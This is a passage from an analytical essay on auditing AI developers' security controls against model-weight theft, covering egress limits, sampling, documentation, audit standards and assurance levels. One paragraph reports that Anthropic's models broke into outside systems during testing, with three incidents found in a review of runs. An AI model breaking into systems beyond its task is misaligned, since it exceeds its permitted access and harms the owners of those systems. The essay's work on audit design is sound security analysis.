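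So an audit of just one control, the egress limit, has to cover the connections, the drives, the alarm, the people on duty and the change history. This is still much smaller than an audit of 100 controls, but if the auditors report only that they "tested the egress limit", readers can't tell whether they checked all of these or looked briefly at one setting.

Even the whole package wouldn't protect algorithmic insights, prevent sabotage, or stop someone from using a model without taking its weights. In April 2026, as ai.rud.is recounts, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an access key, which let them use Anthropic models, including the restricted Mythos Preview. The path was open for about two weeks. They took no weights, so even a perfect egress limit would not have detected this.

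### Six routes side by side

Now suppose a developer has no choke point, and an attacker could steal the weights by any one of six routes. One might run through an old backup, another through a cloud provider's administrators, and another through a copy on a customer's premises. Unlike Anthropic's six vectors, each of these is a complete route to the weights.

An auditor examines two of the six routes thoroughly, and experts judge from her findings that an attacker has a 1% chance of getting through each one in a year. This assumption favours the audit, because turning test results into such probabilities takes a lot of judgement. Nobody has examined the other four, and the chance for each could be anywhere from 0 to 30%.

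If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one of them fails is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₆).

If the four unexamined routes are perfectly secure, the chance that an attacker succeeds by at least one route is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. If each of the four has a 30% chance of being breached, the total is 1 − 0.99² × 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Without any audit, the range would have been 0 to 88%. The auditor may have done excellent work on the two examined routes, but a customer has learned almost nothing about whether the weights are safe.

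| Routes confirmed at 1% | Lowest possible total | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 88% |
| Two | 2% | 76% |
| Four | 4% | 53% |
| Five | 5% | 33% |
| All six | 6% | 6% |

Confirming the last route lowers the worst case by more than twice as much as confirming the first two. An audit of parallel routes is therefore most useful when it covers nearly all of them, and testing only a few to save money gives much less benefit.

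For parallel routes, testing one control is informative mainly when the control fails. If the auditor finds that one route has a 30% chance of failure, the total risk is at least 30% however good the others are. Roughly the opposite is true of a choke point. If the control there passes its test, that puts a ceiling on the total risk. If it fails, the developer has lost an important layer, but the thief still has to get in.

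Suppose the same developer installs an egress limit that all six routes must pass through, and that the limit, the alarm and the people on duty together stop 95% of thefts in progress. If attackers reach the weights with the worst-case probability of 76%, they steal them about 4% of the time. If they always reach the weights, they steal them 5% of the time, so the reader can conclude that the total chance of theft is at most 5% without knowing anything about the four unexamined routes.

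### What the independence assumption hides

Both calculations treat failures as independent, but in a real company they often share a cause. One stolen administrator password might open several routes, or the same overworked team might neglect the controls on all of them.

For parallel routes, shared causes can make the true total lower than the formula suggests. If the four unexamined routes always fail together, with a 30% chance, the total is about 31% instead of 76%. For successive stages, shared causes usually raise the risk. An intruder with an administrator's password could reach the weights and then switch off the egress limit, so his chance of getting past the limit would be much higher than 5% and the ceiling in the last example would no longer hold. An auditor who tests a choke point should therefore check that the people who can reach the weights can't also change the limit.

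The formula also does not account for thieves choosing which route to attack. If a developer announces that an outside firm has confirmed its approval rule, a sensible thief will target the backup or the cloud provider instead, and the chance of failure there will rise. Publicizing the audit may therefore make the untested routes somewhat more dangerous.

### The weakest-link objection

Some people in security would say that this makes narrow audits pointless, because a system is only as secure as its weakest control, and a narrow audit examines a control that somebody already had reason to think was strong.

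Anthropic makes a similar argument about its own defences in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. It writes that security is "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link", so it has to get many small things right. As of 19 October 2026, its target is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. If the weakest-link argument is correct, attackers will look for the weaknesses that remain. Anthropic has redacted parts of the roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can't judge how much those weaknesses matter. Also on 19 October, it added goals for the physical security of data centres and for platform security, because it is building more of its own data centres. A new data centre can have weaknesses that did not exist at the last audit.

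The weakest control may also belong to another company. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a LessWrong forum post about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (its published safety commitments), argues that model weights are at most as secure as the cloud companies whose computers hold them. The post's author thought Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate spies at those companies and probably couldn't. According to the post, Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, replied briefly that a policy change of 14 May 2025 addressed the concern. In that change, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from its security standard, along with insiders working for a state. The author inferred that Anthropic counts executives at its cloud providers as sophisticated insiders.

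The change may settle whether Anthropic is keeping its promise, but it does not stop a cloud executive who could copy the weights on 13 May from copying them on 15 May. An auditor working to the amended standard could correctly report no problems with either the approval rule or the egress limit without examining that executive's access.

When a thief has to get through several stages in turn, one strong stage can stop him even if the others are weak. An egress limit, which restricts how much data can leave the network, reduces the damage however he got in, so testing it is useful even to someone who knows nothing about the security of staff laptops. The comparison of security to a chain, which fails if any link fails, fits parallel routes better, because a thief can choose the weakest one.

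The weakest-link objection is strong against testing a single entrance. It also applies to an egress limit (a limit on data leaving the developer's systems), which is only as good as the least guarded way out. But the objection is weaker when the test covers the egress limit together with everything it depends on, because a developer can count its ways out more easily than its ways in. Engineers can trace the cables that leave a building and keep a register of its drives, but nobody can list every trick that might persuade an employee to give up a password.

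Two-party control would be close to a choke point if nobody could read the weights without a second person's approval, but much less of one if the weights sit unencrypted on hundreds of servers. Some of Anthropic's other listed controls also act late in an attack. For example, the rule against sensitive operations from unapproved network locations works against a stolen password however the thief got it, unless the thief is using a hijacked machine on an approved network. Binary allowlisting and other controls that block only one route of attack probably belong in a wider audit, unless there is a specific reason to think that route is open.

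### Who picks the controls

All of this assumes that the auditor chooses what to test. If the developer chooses instead, it can make the result nearly worthless without hiding or falsifying anything.

Suppose two developers have 100 controls each, of which 70 work at the weaker developer and 95 at the stronger. If an auditor picks five controls at random, all five pass about 17% of the time at the weaker developer (0.7⁵) and about 77% of the time at the stronger (0.95⁵). For a reader who initially thought a company was equally likely to be either one, a clean result raises the probability that it is the stronger to about 82%. A clean result on ten random controls raises it to about 95%.

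If the developers choose which five controls are tested, the weaker one can choose from the 70 that work. Provided it knows which ones work, it will pass every time, and so will the stronger one, so the result leaves the reader at 50%. Testing ten or twenty controls wouldn't help either.

Most developers know of some of their broken controls but not all. Suppose the weaker developer knows of 20 of its 30 and the stronger one knows of three of its five, and each offers the auditor five controls picked at random from those it doesn't know are broken. The weaker developer then passes about half the time and the stronger about 90% of the time. The test still separates them, but much less well than if the five had been picked at random from all the controls. The more a weak developer knows about its own failures, the less the auditor learns from the controls it chooses.

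Anthropic's four controls from 2025 and ten from 2026 are selections of this kind, since the company chose which ones to describe. That is acceptable in a public explanation, but if an auditor tested only those controls and found them all in order, readers would have little reason to assume the same of the other hundred.

Letting the developer choose which control to test does less harm when the control is a choke point. All outbound traffic has to pass the egress limit, so the conclusion about theft over the network follows from a clean result even if the developer suggested the test and the limit is not typical of the company's controls. That conclusion also requires that there be no other way out, and the developer may have supplied the network diagram showing this, so the diagram is what the auditor most needs to check herself.

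### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to let the auditor choose which controls to test. It makes more sense to test the choke points, such as the limit on outbound data, every time and draw the remaining controls at random than to draw them all at random. A fully random sample estimates what share of the controls work, but it may not show whether the important ones do, because it is as likely to include visitors' badges as the limit on outbound data.

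The auditor needs a complete list of controls to draw a random sample from, so she should check that the developer's inventory is complete, just as she would check its list of accesses. She can compare the inventory with an outside catalogue, such as the measures that RAND assigns to a security level, and ask about anything missing, since a missing control may be a more serious problem than a failed one.

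The auditor can also reveal her choice late. If a developer learns in January which five controls she will test in June, it can repair those five and neglect the rest. The developer could instead hand over a fixed inventory of controls in January and learn the selection a few days before the tests, or that morning for something as simple as running a program on laptops. With short notice, the right engineers may be away, and a careless test could interrupt service to customers. The auditor can reduce these risks by warning one or two people who have agreed to keep quiet. If the developer repairs a control during the notice period anyway, its records from the previous quarter should still show how the control used to work.

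None of this helps readers who don't know how the auditor made the selection. The report should therefore list what the audit left out and who decided to leave it out. Developers can reasonably object that a detailed list of untested controls could guide an attacker, so the public version could name broad categories, such as suppliers, physical security and cloud providers, while a regulator receives the details in confidence. Anthropic already keeps two versions of its roadmap and gives the unredacted one to its full-time employees and board. If it gave an auditor the unredacted version of its August risk report, she could tell readers whether any of the six hidden caveats concerned a control she had tested.

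After its models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and reported three incidents. The office of US Representative Casar asked in a follow-up letter which period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered, and whether the company could now affirm that there had been no other incidents.

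## Why the control process must be documented, recorded and stable

Casar's office asked about Anthropic's records rather than its defences. The company's count of three incidents is reassuring if its review covered every run, but much less so if it left out the months or models with the most problems. Someone auditing a single control has the same difficulty. She can choose a good control and test it carefully, but the result will still mean little if the developer never wrote down how the control should work, recorded only part of its use, or changed it halfway through the audit period.

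### What the auditor needs before she starts

A control is ready for this kind of audit when it has a written description, a named owner, complete records, a list of exceptions and bypasses, a settled boundary and enough time in operation.

Without a written description of the control process, the auditor has no criteria to test against. If the rule for approving access to model weights exists only as a habit, one engineer may tell the auditor that a manager must approve each access, another that any colleague can, and a third that the evaluation team needs no approval. Almost every access would then comply with one of these versions. If the auditor instead wrote a rule based on what people already do, their behavior would nearly always comply with it.

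The description can be short. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, and its standard *AS 2201* covers audits of the controls that keep a company's accounts accurate. *AS 2201* allows for smaller companies having less formal documents, in which case the auditor can combine interviews with watching the work or repeating it herself. For the approval rule, half a page may be enough if it states who may approve, what the approver has to check, and where the approval is recorded. The approval software's settings can't replace this description, because they show only what the software does, and the auditor also needs to know what the developer wanted it to do.

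The owner is the person responsible for the control. Without one, nobody can tell the auditor whether an odd case was a mistake, confirm that nothing changed in May, or fix the problems she finds. Under AS 2201, she must also determine whether the person performing the control has the necessary authority and competence, which is hard if the job falls to whoever is on shift. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) advise developers to make a specific person or team responsible for each audit finding.

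Auditors draw their samples from the developer's records, so those records need to be complete. Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, on audit evidence, auditors should test whether information from the company is accurate and complete, or test the controls that keep it so. Incomplete information can also undermine the control itself. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), an American auditors' organisation, notes that a control that uses a system-generated report depends partly on the controls over that report's accuracy and completeness. If a manager at the developer reviews a weekly list of accesses to the weights, and the list omits one cluster of servers, she could miss a theft from that cluster however carefully she reads. The developer also has to keep its records long enough for the auditor to examine them. If it deletes its logs after 30 days, an auditor who arrives on 1 July can see the logs for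 June but not for April or May.

A developer with an approval rule will probably also have ways around it, such as an emergency account for when the approval service is down. This is reasonable as long as someone lists these accounts and records who used them and why. Otherwise the auditor can't tell permitted emergency use from a violation, and she won't know where to look for access that bypassed the approval system.

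The boundary has to stay the same for the whole period. If the developer moves half its weights to a new cloud provider in May and nobody decides whether accesses there count, "every access had approval" could mean only the accesses at the old provider. The auditing standard AS 2201 deals with a similar problem when one company buys another. The audit should include any business acquired by the assessment date, and if the US securities regulator lets a company leave one out, the auditor has to disclose the exclusion. An AI developer that opens a new cluster during an audit could follow the same rule.

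Finally, the control needs to have run long enough to produce a usable sample. At a developer with 600 accesses a quarter, the approval rule produces 60 cases in about nine days. A quarterly review of who may approve requests would take 15 years to produce as many. Even if all four reviews in a year were clean, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 53%, so the auditor should read all four closely instead of sampling.

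### An access log that misses a route

Suppose a developer's access log for one quarter contains 400 requests for the weights. The auditor matches each request to an approval and reports a failure rate of 0%. In the same quarter, infrastructure engineers opened the weights 40 times through a maintenance tool that attaches a copy of a whole disk. The tool bypasses the approval system and writes nothing to the access log, so the true failure rate was 40 out of 440 accesses, or about 9%.

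Testing more requests would not have helped, since she tested all 400. With a complete list of the 440 accesses, a random sample of just 60 would have had a better than 99% chance of including at least one of the 40. An auditor with limited hours should therefore usually check that the list is complete before she enlarges the sample.

The auditor might find the maintenance tool by asking the infrastructure engineers how they repair a broken server at night. The disk system may also count copies, and she could compare that count with the repair tickets. A developer that tracks its bypasses would have told her about the tool on the first day. All 40 accesses may well have been honest repairs, but a thief on the infrastructure team could have used the same tool and left the same clean log.

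### A process that changes halfway through

Complete records don't help much if they describe a process that no longer exists. Suppose the developer handled approvals by email until 25 May and then switched to approval software. The auditor draws 25 accesses at random from April to June, and all pass. The upper bound on the failure rate, by the sampling formula, is about 11%.

However, only 10 of the 25 accesses took place after the switch. The other 15 are evidence about the email process. For the software the developer now uses, the auditor has 10 clean cases, so the upper bound is about 26%.

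The 11% is still a correct bound on the share of accesses in the whole quarter that lacked approval, so it is useful to someone who wants to know how well the developer controlled its weights that spring. A customer deciding in July whether to trust the developer needs the 26% bound for the new process. The auditor can lower that bound to 11% by testing 15 more accesses from after the switch, which takes little work if she knows when the switch happened. If nobody recorded the date, she can't tell which of her cases belong to which process.

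Some changes to the control process are too small to matter. If the developer only reworded the request form, the auditor can reasonably count all 25 cases together, but she needs the change history to make that judgement and should give her reason in the report.

### How long a repaired control has to run

Developers often change a control because it failed, and they will want the auditor to test the new version soon. The PCAOB's AS 2201 sets no minimum number of days that the new control must be in effect. The auditor may rely on it if it meets the same objective and has been in effect for "a sufficient period" for her to test its design and operation. She has to balance testing over a longer period against testing close to the date of the conclusion, since both give more evidence.

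PCAOB's *AS 6115* is closer to a limited-scope security audit. Under it, an auditor checks whether a serious weakness reported in an earlier audit still exists, and gives no opinion on the company's other controls. The time she needs depends on how often the control operates. If it runs daily or almost continuously, she can generally get enough evidence for almost any date management chooses. If it is part of preparing the quarterly or annual accounts, she typically has to wait until the company prepares them. The approval rule belongs with the daily controls, while an annual drill for cutting off a data theft is more like a control over the annual accounts.

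Under the same standard, the auditor must test every control that the stated objective depends on, including older ones that already worked. She may find that she can't do this without a full audit. The PCAOB also considers weaknesses with pervasive effects a poor fit for such a narrow engagement. In security, one such weakness might be a developer's failure to track who has administrator rights, because that affects nearly every other control.

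Accounting rules let an auditor give an opinion on a company's controls as of 31 December without testing a control that the company replaced in October. This suits AI security badly, because a company can still correct errors in its accounts, but an AI developer can't get back copied weights. A developer that repaired its approval rule on 10 June could get a clean report as of 30 June even if someone had stolen its weights in May. Readers who worry about theft therefore need a report that covers a period, like a SOC 2 Type 2 report, rather than a single date, like a Type 1 report. If the auditor did not test the old control, she should tell them.

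### Relying on software that has not changed

Retesting every control each year is expensive, so the PCAOB allows a shortcut called benchmarking for fully automated controls. The auditor tests the control once to set a baseline. In later years, she may conclude without repeating the tests that the control still works, as long as she verifies that it has not changed. The general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations must also be effective, and she has to keep testing them.

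An unchanged program can behave differently if its data changes. The PCAOB's example is a program that calculates interest from a table of rates, which goes wrong if somebody alters the table. Approval software depends on its list of approvers in the same way. If the list grows from six senior engineers to the whole research department, the control becomes much weaker. The auditor would need to check the list as well as the program.

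Benchmarking works best when the software is stable, the auditor can match the control to a specific program, and there is a reliable record of when the company last built each program. Purchased software can be especially suitable if the vendor doesn't let customers modify it. An approval tool that a developer's own engineers wrote and update every week is a poor candidate. Even a good baseline needs to be renewed eventually, and the PCAOB leaves the interval to the auditor's judgement. One factor the auditor should consider is the consequences of an error in the control, which suggests renewing the baseline often when the control protects model weights.

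### How much a pass should change a reader's mind

A test is informative if sound and unsound controls tend to get different results. The usual measure is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of a result if the control is sound divided by its probability if the control is unsound. A reader multiplies her odds that the control is sound by this ratio to get her odds after the test.

Suppose she starts with a 50% probability that a developer's approval rule is sound. If sound controls pass the audit 90% of the time and unsound ones pass 10% of the time, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 9, and a pass raises her probability to 90%. Now suppose the access log is incomplete, so the auditor can't see many of the failures. Unsound controls then pass 60% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.5, and a pass raises her probability only to 60%.

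| State of the records | Sound control passes | Unsound control passes | Chance it is sound after a pass | Chance it is sound after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Access log misses some routes | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Too few records to show much | 30% | 20% | 60% | 47% |

These pass rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI developers. The calculation still shows how much the value of a pass depends on the records, and why repeating a weak audit is a poor remedy. With a ratio of 1.5, a reader would need six independent passes to get from 50% to 90%. In practice the passes wouldn't be independent, because the log would miss the same maintenance tool every time.

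### When a developer fails for lack of paperwork

The last row of the table describes a developer that keeps so few records that even a sound control usually fails the audit. A failure there lowers the reader's probability that the control is sound only from 50% to 47%, so the reader learns little from it. The developer's engineers may ask each other before every access but never write it down.

The auditor should therefore report accesses that she found had no approval separately from those whose approval she couldn't determine. The PCAOB notes in AS 2201 that an auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control is ineffective than to conclude that it works. One clear case of an unauthorized person opening the weights might be enough to show that a control is ineffective, but an access that she can't judge either way doesn't support that conclusion.

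A missing access log should worry a reader much more than a missing policy document. Without the log, nobody at the company can detect a theft or investigate one afterwards, so its absence is itself a security failure. A developer with no policy document may still be secure if its software enforces the approval rule.

### Whether to audit a developer that is not ready

Fast-growing companies are especially likely to lack some of these preconditions. Gomez and colleagues warn that rapid growth can cause significant deviations from established processes, especially when it creates new teams. They give the example of Anthropic, which doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025. It is unclear whether an auditor should start work at such a company or wait.

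Under AS 6115, management must support its claim that a weakness is gone with sufficient evidence, including documentation. If it doesn't, the PCAOB forbids the auditor to complete the engagement. Under similar rules, a developer would have reason to wait until it had such evidence, because otherwise it would pay for an audit with no conclusion. It could start instead with a *readiness review*, in which a reviewer checks whether the preconditions are in place and lists the gaps for the company, without concluding whether the control works. Accountants make a similar check before accepting a job. IRBA's *SAAEPS 1*, South African guidance on sustainability reports, helps them decide whether an engagement has a rational purpose, an appropriate subject and suitable criteria.

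A developer could also ask for a design-only audit, which needs a description but no records, so it can happen in the first week of a new approval rule. Under AS 6115, however, evidence of design alone does not provide reasonable assurance. A reviewer who writes a missing policy should not audit it later, because she would have a conflict of interest.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers start embedded assessments now. Outside evaluators, usually working in the company's offices, get much the same access to its systems, staff and documents as an employee would. The paper concentrates on the risks from developers' own use of AI, but it suggests that such assessments could extend to the protection of model weights. These evaluators can question engineers or try to get past a control themselves, so they depend less on tidy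 records than an auditor who samples approvals.

Another argument for starting now is that missing records are a useful finding. A board or a regulator would want to know that the developer can't list who opened its weights between April and June. Setting an audit date may also force people to write things down, which is easy to postpone when nobody is going to read the result, though how well this works at AI developers is unknown. Without a date, a company could spend years preparing for its first audit.

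The two sides disagree less than it seems, because under agreed-upon procedures the auditor can start immediately by reporting which records exist and which don't, and give an opinion on the control only once there is enough to test. What the developer should do first depends on what is missing. It can write a missing description in a week, but it can't create an access log for a quarter that has already passed. If it starts logging on 1 July, the first audit of a full quarter can't begin until October. The readiness review should therefore happen early, and the developer should agree to a date for the full audit before the review starts.

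### Good documents and bad practice

An audit that requires a developer to write documents may produce only the documents, without changing the developer's security practices. Gomez and colleagues cite the American credit bureau Equifax, which suffered a major breach in 2017. Investigators found that the company had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies but had not patched known vulnerabilities, which attackers exploited. An auditor who checked only whether those documents existed would have found nothing wrong.

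Guidelines can encourage developers to write policies without putting them into practice. The Cloud Security Alliance wants developers to "establish, document, approve, communicate, apply, evaluate and maintain" their audit policies, and a developer could show that it had done the first four without changing how anyone works. But the same guidelines also call for follow-up assessments to confirm that repairs work, and suggest attacking the systems as one way to check.

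For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, a 2026 article in *Scientific American*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks that an auditor with a million documents can do no more than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. That goes too far for the approval rule, since a short program can usefully read a million log entries. But he is right that the engineers know whether anyone takes the rule seriously. He also warns that auditors who work alongside a company's staff may become friends with them and find it harder to criticize the company. That risk is smaller in an audit of one control, which should take only days or weeks.

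The PCAOB's AS 2201 ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily give, from least to most: asking people, watching them work, reading documents, and repeating the control oneself. For the approval rule, the auditor could have an engineer submit a request with a weak reason, such as "testing", and see whether the approver rejects it. An approver at a company that complies only on paper would probably approve it within seconds.

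She should also look at when people created the records. An approval the software stamped in April is better evidence than a spreadsheet of approvals somebody compiled the week before she arrived. Under AS 1105, the PCAOB expects auditors to change their procedures or do more work when something suggests a forgery or an undisclosed alteration, though it does not expect them to be experts in spotting forged documents. AS 2201 requires auditors to change their tests from year to year, which makes it harder for the company to prepare only the records the auditor will read.

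### When a result expires

Even a good result describes the control only as it was during the audit. As a rough illustration, if the developer has a 3% chance each week of changing something that matters to the approval rule, the chance that nothing has changed is 0.97¹³, or about 67%, after a quarter and about 21% after a year. A reader of a year-old report should therefore probably assume that it describes a different control from the one now in use.

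In practice, changes tend to come in groups, around product launches, office moves or incidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a significant restructuring of the company's internal research systems after July. Such a restructuring could make several earlier audit results outdated at once.

For the approval rule, these changes should void the result until somebody retests it:

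- a new version of the approval or login software, or new settings in either
- a change in who may approve requests
- a new place where the developer stores weights, or a new route to them
- a replacement of the logging system, or a gap in the logs
- a reorganisation that leaves the control without its owner

The release of a new model is not on the list. If its weights are in the same storage under the same rule, the old result still applies.

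Brundage and colleagues propose that every finding state the conditions under which it holds, and that it lapse automatically when they no longer do. The company would tell its auditor about planned changes in advance. The authors admit that there is no consensus yet on how large a change should trigger a new certification, and they warn auditors against overreacting to small ones. This is a serious problem for an audit of a whole company, but much less so for one control, because the auditor can fit the conditions into a sentence:

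> This result applies through 31 December, as long as the approval software remains at version 4.2 and its list of nine approvers does not change.

When one of the conditions fails, the auditor can often retest just the affected part. If two new approvers join the list, she needs to check only those two people, not another quarter's accesses. AS 2201 has a similar procedure for updating an interim result. The auditor considers how risky the control is, how strong the earlier evidence was, how much time has passed, and whether anything important may have changed. In low-risk cases, asking management may be enough. It probably isn't enough for a control against dishonest insiders, because the manager who answers could be one of them.

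A retest has to be quick to be useful. Gomez and colleagues describe rapid reviews that provide limited assurance in six to eight weeks, which is up to half the typical interval between major model releases. A retest of one control should take days, especially if the auditor agreed on access and contracts beforehand. Charnock and colleagues think assessments should run continuously, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or material changes. They see periodic reviews as a stopgap for companies where continuous assessment isn't yet feasible.

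Much of the continuous part can be automated. The program that matches accesses to approvals can run every night instead of once a quarter, so an unapproved access shows up the next morning. It can also compare the software's settings and the list of approvers with those the auditor tested, and alert her if they differ. Readers then know the date on which the result expires.

A nightly program can also fail without anyone noticing, as Anthropic's bioweapon filters did. The auditor can guard against this by arranging a harmless unapproved access every week or so and checking that the program reports it. Gomez and colleagues add that continuous auditing needs a large initial investment, specialist staff, and protection for the data it collects. These costs should be modest for a single control at a large developer, because most of the data is already in the logs.

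### A short readiness test

An auditor can find out in a day or two whether a control is ready, before either side commits to a full audit. She asks the developer for six things and checks each one.

| Ask for | The control is ready if |
|---|---|
| The written rule | Two engineers, asked separately, describe the same rule |
| The owner | One person can explain the most recent unusual case |
| Every access in the past week | The list includes a harmless access that the auditor arranged without warning the people who keep the log |
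| Exceptions and bypasses | The list includes emergency accounts and maintenance tools, with a reason for each |
| Every place that holds the weights | The list matches a second source, such as storage bills |
| The date of the last change | The change history confirms it, and the control has since handled enough cases to test |

An empty list of exceptions should make the auditor more suspicious, because few companies run a strict rule for months without making an exception. If the developer lacks only the written rule or the owner, it can fix that in a week or two and then go ahead. If the arranged access is missing from the list, the auditor should postpone any opinion and tell the board immediately, because a thief's access could be missing too.

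## How limited audits compare with full-scope audits

A developer that passes the readiness test for its approval rule can have an outside firm audit that rule within weeks. A full-scope audit costs a good deal more. The extra money pays for more tests of the same kind and for work that an audit of a single control doesn't include.

### What a full-scope audit adds

Controls can fail in combination even when each works alone. Suppose the approval rule works as written, and the help desk resets a lost password for anyone who gives the right employee number. An engineer who knows a colleague's number can have her password reset, log in under her name and approve his own request for the weights. The staff have followed both rules, and an auditor who tested either one alone could well have passed it. A full-scope auditor can't check every combination either, since a developer with 100 controls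 has 4,950 pairs. But she can follow the weights from the training cluster to the last backup and work out which controls depend on each other.

In a limited audit of the approval rule, the auditor starts from the developer's list of places that hold model weights and has time for only one or two checks of it. A full-scope auditor can spend a week looking for places missing from the list, such as a test cluster that a subsidiary rents or a chip maker that engineers sent a copy to for help tracing a fault.

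Access records also show little about governance. A security team may run every control well until a launch is late and the head of research suspends the approval rule for two weeks. A full-scope auditor can find out whether the head of research has the power to do that and whether the board would be told. Brundage and colleagues give another reason to study governance, which is that auditors can better judge how far to trust a document if they know how staff produced it and what incentives they had.

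Full-scope audits should also cover suppliers. But few developers can make a large cloud company open its data centres to their auditor, so the auditor often has to rely on the cloud company's own audit reports. This is better than ignoring the supplier, but the auditor's conclusion about the security of the model weights then depends partly on what another auditor chose to include in scope.

Risks that nobody listed are harder still to catch. A full-scope audit doesn't guarantee that anyone will look for them, because a team working from a 300-item standard can stop once it has checked every item. To find them, auditors need spare time and permission to follow up on anything that looks odd.

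### How a correct audit can mislead

The main argument against narrow audits is that they can lead to the abstraction error, which is judging a whole company by one part of it. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen.

They call the first *portfolio blindness*, which means auditing only the most visible or best-behaved system. Developers keep many models, including intermediate versions, copies adapted for particular customers, and copies transferred to a customer's data centre. An auditor could find perfect control over the flagship model's weights and miss a nearly identical version on a research server that any employee can read.

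*Configuration drift* means that the system in use no longer matches the one the auditor examined. The paper's examples are mostly settings around a model, such as filters and access to tools, but a list of approvers can also drift. *Non-compositional* safety and security means that a system can be unsafe or insecure even when each of its components is sound, as with the approval rule and the help desk.

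The last form, *boundary mismatch*, matters most for theft. A company may protect its public service very well, with strong logins and abuse monitoring, but leave its weight storage or research code comparatively exposed. An auditor who examined only the public service would correctly report good security, yet a thief who took the weights from storage could run them without any of the service's safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

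The mistake in all these cases is the reader's, because an auditor who writes that 600 recorded accesses had approval has made no claim about the research server. This is why the wording of a limited report matters so much. But the paper points out that people tend to audit what is most legible instead of what is most relevant to risk, often without meaning to. Approval records are some of the most legible security evidence. An industry that began with limited audits could easily end up with hundreds of reports on approvals and very few on how a cloud provider's administrators might copy a disk, even if every report stated its scope honestly.

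The argument is weaker for choke points such as the egress limit. A thorough test of that limit supports a conclusion about network theft from the whole site if the auditor has also looked for other ways out.

Examining the whole company does not by itself prevent mistakes either. A team that spends an hour on each of 100 controls may avoid the abstraction error but still misjudge a third of them.

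### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much readers can rely on an audit of an AI developer. At higher levels, auditors see more of the company, stay longer and take less on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could conclude | What she could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of a model and a limited amount of internal information | She found no glaring problems in the one system she examined | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
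| AAL-2 | Months; extensive internal documents, samples of training logs, interviews across the company | Practice matched policy in the areas she examined, with no basic failure of security controls there | Problems in areas she did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | The company's claims are very likely true, and she would have caught most concealment | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
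| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company's claims hold even if it is actively trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The paper gives these costs with "very high uncertainty". It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, its authors thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment.

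AAL-1 is also called "limited assurance", but this differs from the accountants' term because an AAL reflects both confidence and how much of the company the auditor saw.

A limited security audit is hard to place on the AAL scale because it can combine strong evidence with narrow coverage. An auditor who matches all 600 accesses to their approvals relies on direct evidence, as auditors do at AAL-2 and above, but she examines far less of the company than an AAL-2 auditor would. A developer should therefore not advertise such an audit as meeting any AAL, because readers need to know separately how deep it went and how much it covered.

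A more expensive audit doesn't always reveal more about the risk of theft. Most of the technical work at AAL-1 is testing what a model can do, and the paper's example conclusion is that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That finding doesn't show whether somebody could steal the model. A customer worried about stolen weights would probably learn more from a cheaper audit of the egress limit.

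Even at AAL-2, the auditor assumes that the areas she sampled are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving her. AAL-3 is the first level at which everything the company does is presumed to be in scope.

### Where SOC 2 and ISO 27001 draw the line

When customers want evidence of security, developers often point to two established schemes. Both give the company considerable freedom to decide what the auditor examines, even though they look comprehensive.

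SOC 2 is the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' scheme for reports on companies that provide services to others. The company writes a *system description*, which covers the service and the infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data behind it. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the description is fair and whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively over a period, often three to twelve months.

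Every SOC 2 report covers security, while availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity are optional. The company can also exclude a supplier's controls from the examination, but the report must then name the supplier's service and list the controls the company assumes the supplier has. An AI developer could therefore describe its system as its chat service and API, hosted by a cloud provider. An auditor could test every relevant control in that system for a year and find no exceptions without examining the cluster where the developer trains its next model.

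ISO 27001 is an international standard for an *information security management system*, the process an organisation uses to find security risks, decide what to do about them and check the results. The organisation defines the scope, which may be a single product or office. It then writes a *statement of applicability*, which lists the controls it has decided it needs and gives a reason for leaving out any of the 93 in the standard's own list. A certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller surveillance audits in between.

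The certification auditor mainly checks that this process exists and works. She samples controls but does not vouch for each one, and the company may knowingly accept a risk if the right manager signs off on it. A company can therefore be certified despite a weakness that everyone involved knows about, as long as they handled it according to the rules.

Outsiders usually can't find out whether the reports that AI developers hold cover training clusters and weight storage. A SOC 2 report contains a description of the system that was audited, but companies usually show the report only to customers and others who agree to keep it confidential. An ISO certificate has a short scope statement, which may say something like "the development and operation of AI products". That could include weight storage or not.

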